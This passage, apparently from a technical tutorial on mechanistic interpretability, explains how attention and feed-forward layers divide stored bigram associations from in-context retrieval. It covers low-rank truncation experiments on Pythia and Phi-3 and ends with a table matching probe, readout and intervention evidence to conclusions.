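Within about five training steps, the model gave the generic token a probability close to 1. It learned to retrieve the right answer more slowly. Chen and colleagues explain this order with a simplified model that has one attention layer, one linear feed-forward layer and trainable weights that start at zero. Each position already contains the current and previous tokens. After one gradient step, the generic token's lead over the other tokens is approximately

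$$\text{feed-forward: } \eta_f\, \alpha , \qquad \text{attention: } \frac{\eta_v\, \alpha}{N} ,$$

where $\alpha$ is the generic token's probability after a trigger, $N$ is the number of ordinary tokens, and $\eta_f$ and $\eta_v$ are learning rates. The feed-forward layer receives the same input, the trigger, in every example. The attention layer at first averages over the whole sequence, in which any one token has a share of only about $1/N$. With equal learning rates and 65 characters, the feed-forward contribution is about 65 times larger.

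Random variation between training sequences adds noise to both gradients. Chen and colleagues prove that a number of sequences growing only logarithmically with $N$ is enough for the feed-forward signal to be distinguishable from this noise. Their guarantee for attention requires a number roughly proportional to $N$. Because these results are upper bounds on the noise, they show that the feed-forward layer can learn the association from little data, but they don't show that attention can't.

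A second theorem addresses why attention avoids the generic token. Once the feed-forward layer predicts that token, the next update favors positions after a trigger, and slightly more so those that hold correct answers. But the proof requires the generic token to appear less often in the sequence than ordinary tokens. Chen and colleagues point out that the result would reverse if the generic token appeared more often, so this part of the explanation is less secure.

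### When attention stores both

The clean division between the layers depended on the architecture. When the first feed-forward layer was nonlinear and the second was linear, deleting either one improved predictions of the right answer, but deleting the first improved them more. Chen and colleagues also trained a model with no feed-forward layers, so its attention matrices had to support both predictions.

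One experiment replaced the first attention layer's output matrix with low-rank approximations, which keep only its strongest directions. Keeping 12 of 256 directions slightly improved predictions of the right answer, while keeping only 2 ruined them. The improvement suggests that some weaker directions held the generic association.

A simplified problem shows how one matrix can hold both kinds of information. Suppose attention has already retrieved the right answer, which is either b or c, and the value matrix only has to turn it into scores. The generic token g should have a probability of 0.3. The scores when attention retrieves b could be as follows.

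| Part of the score | b | c | g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific to the retrieved token | 4 | −4 | 0 |
| The same for every retrieved token | −1.05 | −1.05 | 2.10 |
| Total | 2.95 | −5.05 | 2.10 |

Softmax turns the totals into probabilities of 0.70 for b, 0.30 for g and almost zero for c. When attention retrieves c, the first row changes sign and the second stays the same. The first row belongs to the matrix's stronger direction, so the best rank-one approximation keeps only that row and gives b a probability of 0.98.

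Chen and colleagues prove a general version of this for two possible answers and generic probabilities between 0.2 and 0.4. The full matrix converges to the correct mixture, but with the rank-one approximation, the generic token's probability shrinks toward zero. In simulations with more answers, the generic association occupied the single direction with the smallest nonzero strength.

The second row of the table is stored information, because it doesn't depend on the sequence, but it reaches the prediction through attention. Finding g in the attention output therefore wouldn't show that g came from the context. Setting the attention output to zero would remove both predictions. Averaging the output over equal numbers of b and c sequences would cancel the first row and keep the second, which alone gives g a probability of 0.92.

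Ravfogel and colleagues found a similar arrangement in a one-layer model without feed-forward layers, trained on subject-attribute pairs. The value matrix learned to map each subject to its usual attribute before it developed the structure that distinguishes true sequences from false ones.

Feed-forward layers are still a likely place for stored bigrams. Chen and colleagues found that, among models with the same total number of parameters, those with fewer feed-forward parameters learned the bigram table less well in the first 100 steps. But feed-forward layers can also use context information, as the late drift in Bietti and colleagues' recall scores suggested. A component's type is therefore only a clue to whether its contribution came from stored bigrams or from context.

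### Truncating feed-forward layers in Pythia

Chen and colleagues looked for the same division in the Pythia models. They replaced one feed-forward matrix with a low-rank approximation instead of deleting whole layers. When they reduced a matrix in the last layer of Pythia-1B to 1.25 percent of its original rank and gave the model the prompt "Madrid is located in", the probability of "the" fell from 0.499 to 0.027, and that of "Spain" rose from 0.079 to 0.300.

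They also used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to a store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is Mary. Pythia-1B began to predict "the" after about 10 training steps, but took about 2,000 steps to give the right name a higher probability than either "the" or the other name. At step 14,000, the right name was 2.3 times as likely as "the" in the full model and 12.3 times as likely after truncation.

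These results fit the idea that some feed-forward weights promote common words that usually follow a preposition. They are weaker evidence than the small-model experiment, since Chen and colleagues searched for the layer and rank that worked best on each task. Choosing these settings on one set of prompts and measuring the effect on another would be a fairer test. Predicting "the" also isn't always a mistake, because the full model completed the prompt with "the north of Spain".

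The Madrid prompt also doesn't separate stored knowledge from context the way the Mary prompt does. "Spain" appears nowhere in the prompt, so the model must combine "Madrid" with a stored fact. Chen and colleagues count this as in-context reasoning because the answer depends on "Madrid" as well as the last word, "in". Truncation seems to have weakened one stored association and exposed another.

On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, truncation raised the accuracy of the model Phi-3 from 56.0 to 66.1 percent with one worked example in the prompt. With the standard eight examples, accuracy fell slightly, from 82.7 to 82.3 percent. Removing weights by truncation therefore does not always help the model reason from context.

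### Matching the evidence to a conclusion

A conclusion about the source of a prediction should rest on several kinds of evidence. The table applies this to the four-token example, where c is the most likely token after a according to the stored bigrams. Fixed readouts here include direct calculations from the weights, and the untrained control applies to both readouts and probes. An intervention counts as having an effect only if it changes the output more than random changes of the same size do.

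| Fitted probe | Fixed readout | Untrained control | Intervention | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovers the stored distribution after a | Shows no bigram table | Probe scores about the same | Not tried | Undecided: the probe may have learned the table from its labels |
| Recovers the stored distribution after a | Shows the table with a as the only input | Readout shows no table | Removing the component makes c less likely after a, whatever came earlier | Stored |
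| Recovers b as the successor of a | Raises the score of b | Probe fails, as does one on recent tokens | Inserting the output from a sequence where d follows a changes the answer to d | Context |
| Recovers b as the successor of a | Does not raise b | Probe fails | Removal and exchange have no effect | Undecided: the information is present, but the model may ignore it or have another copy |
| Recovers both b and the stored distribution | Raises b and also shows the table | Probe for b fails; readout shows no table | The mean over sequences ending in a keeps the stored scores, and an exchange changes the successor | Both, in one component |
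| Recovers which training chain produced the sequence | Finds that chain's table in later weights | Probe fails; readout finds no table | Exchanging the task vector changes which table the model uses | Both: the context selects a stored table |
| Recovers c in a sequence where c also follows a | Raises the score of c | Probe fails | Removing either source leaves c as the top answer | Undecided until the test uses sequences where the sources disagree |
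| Fails to recover the successor | Shows nothing clear | Probe fails | An exchange changes the answer to the donor's successor | Context, probably in a form that a linear probe can't read |
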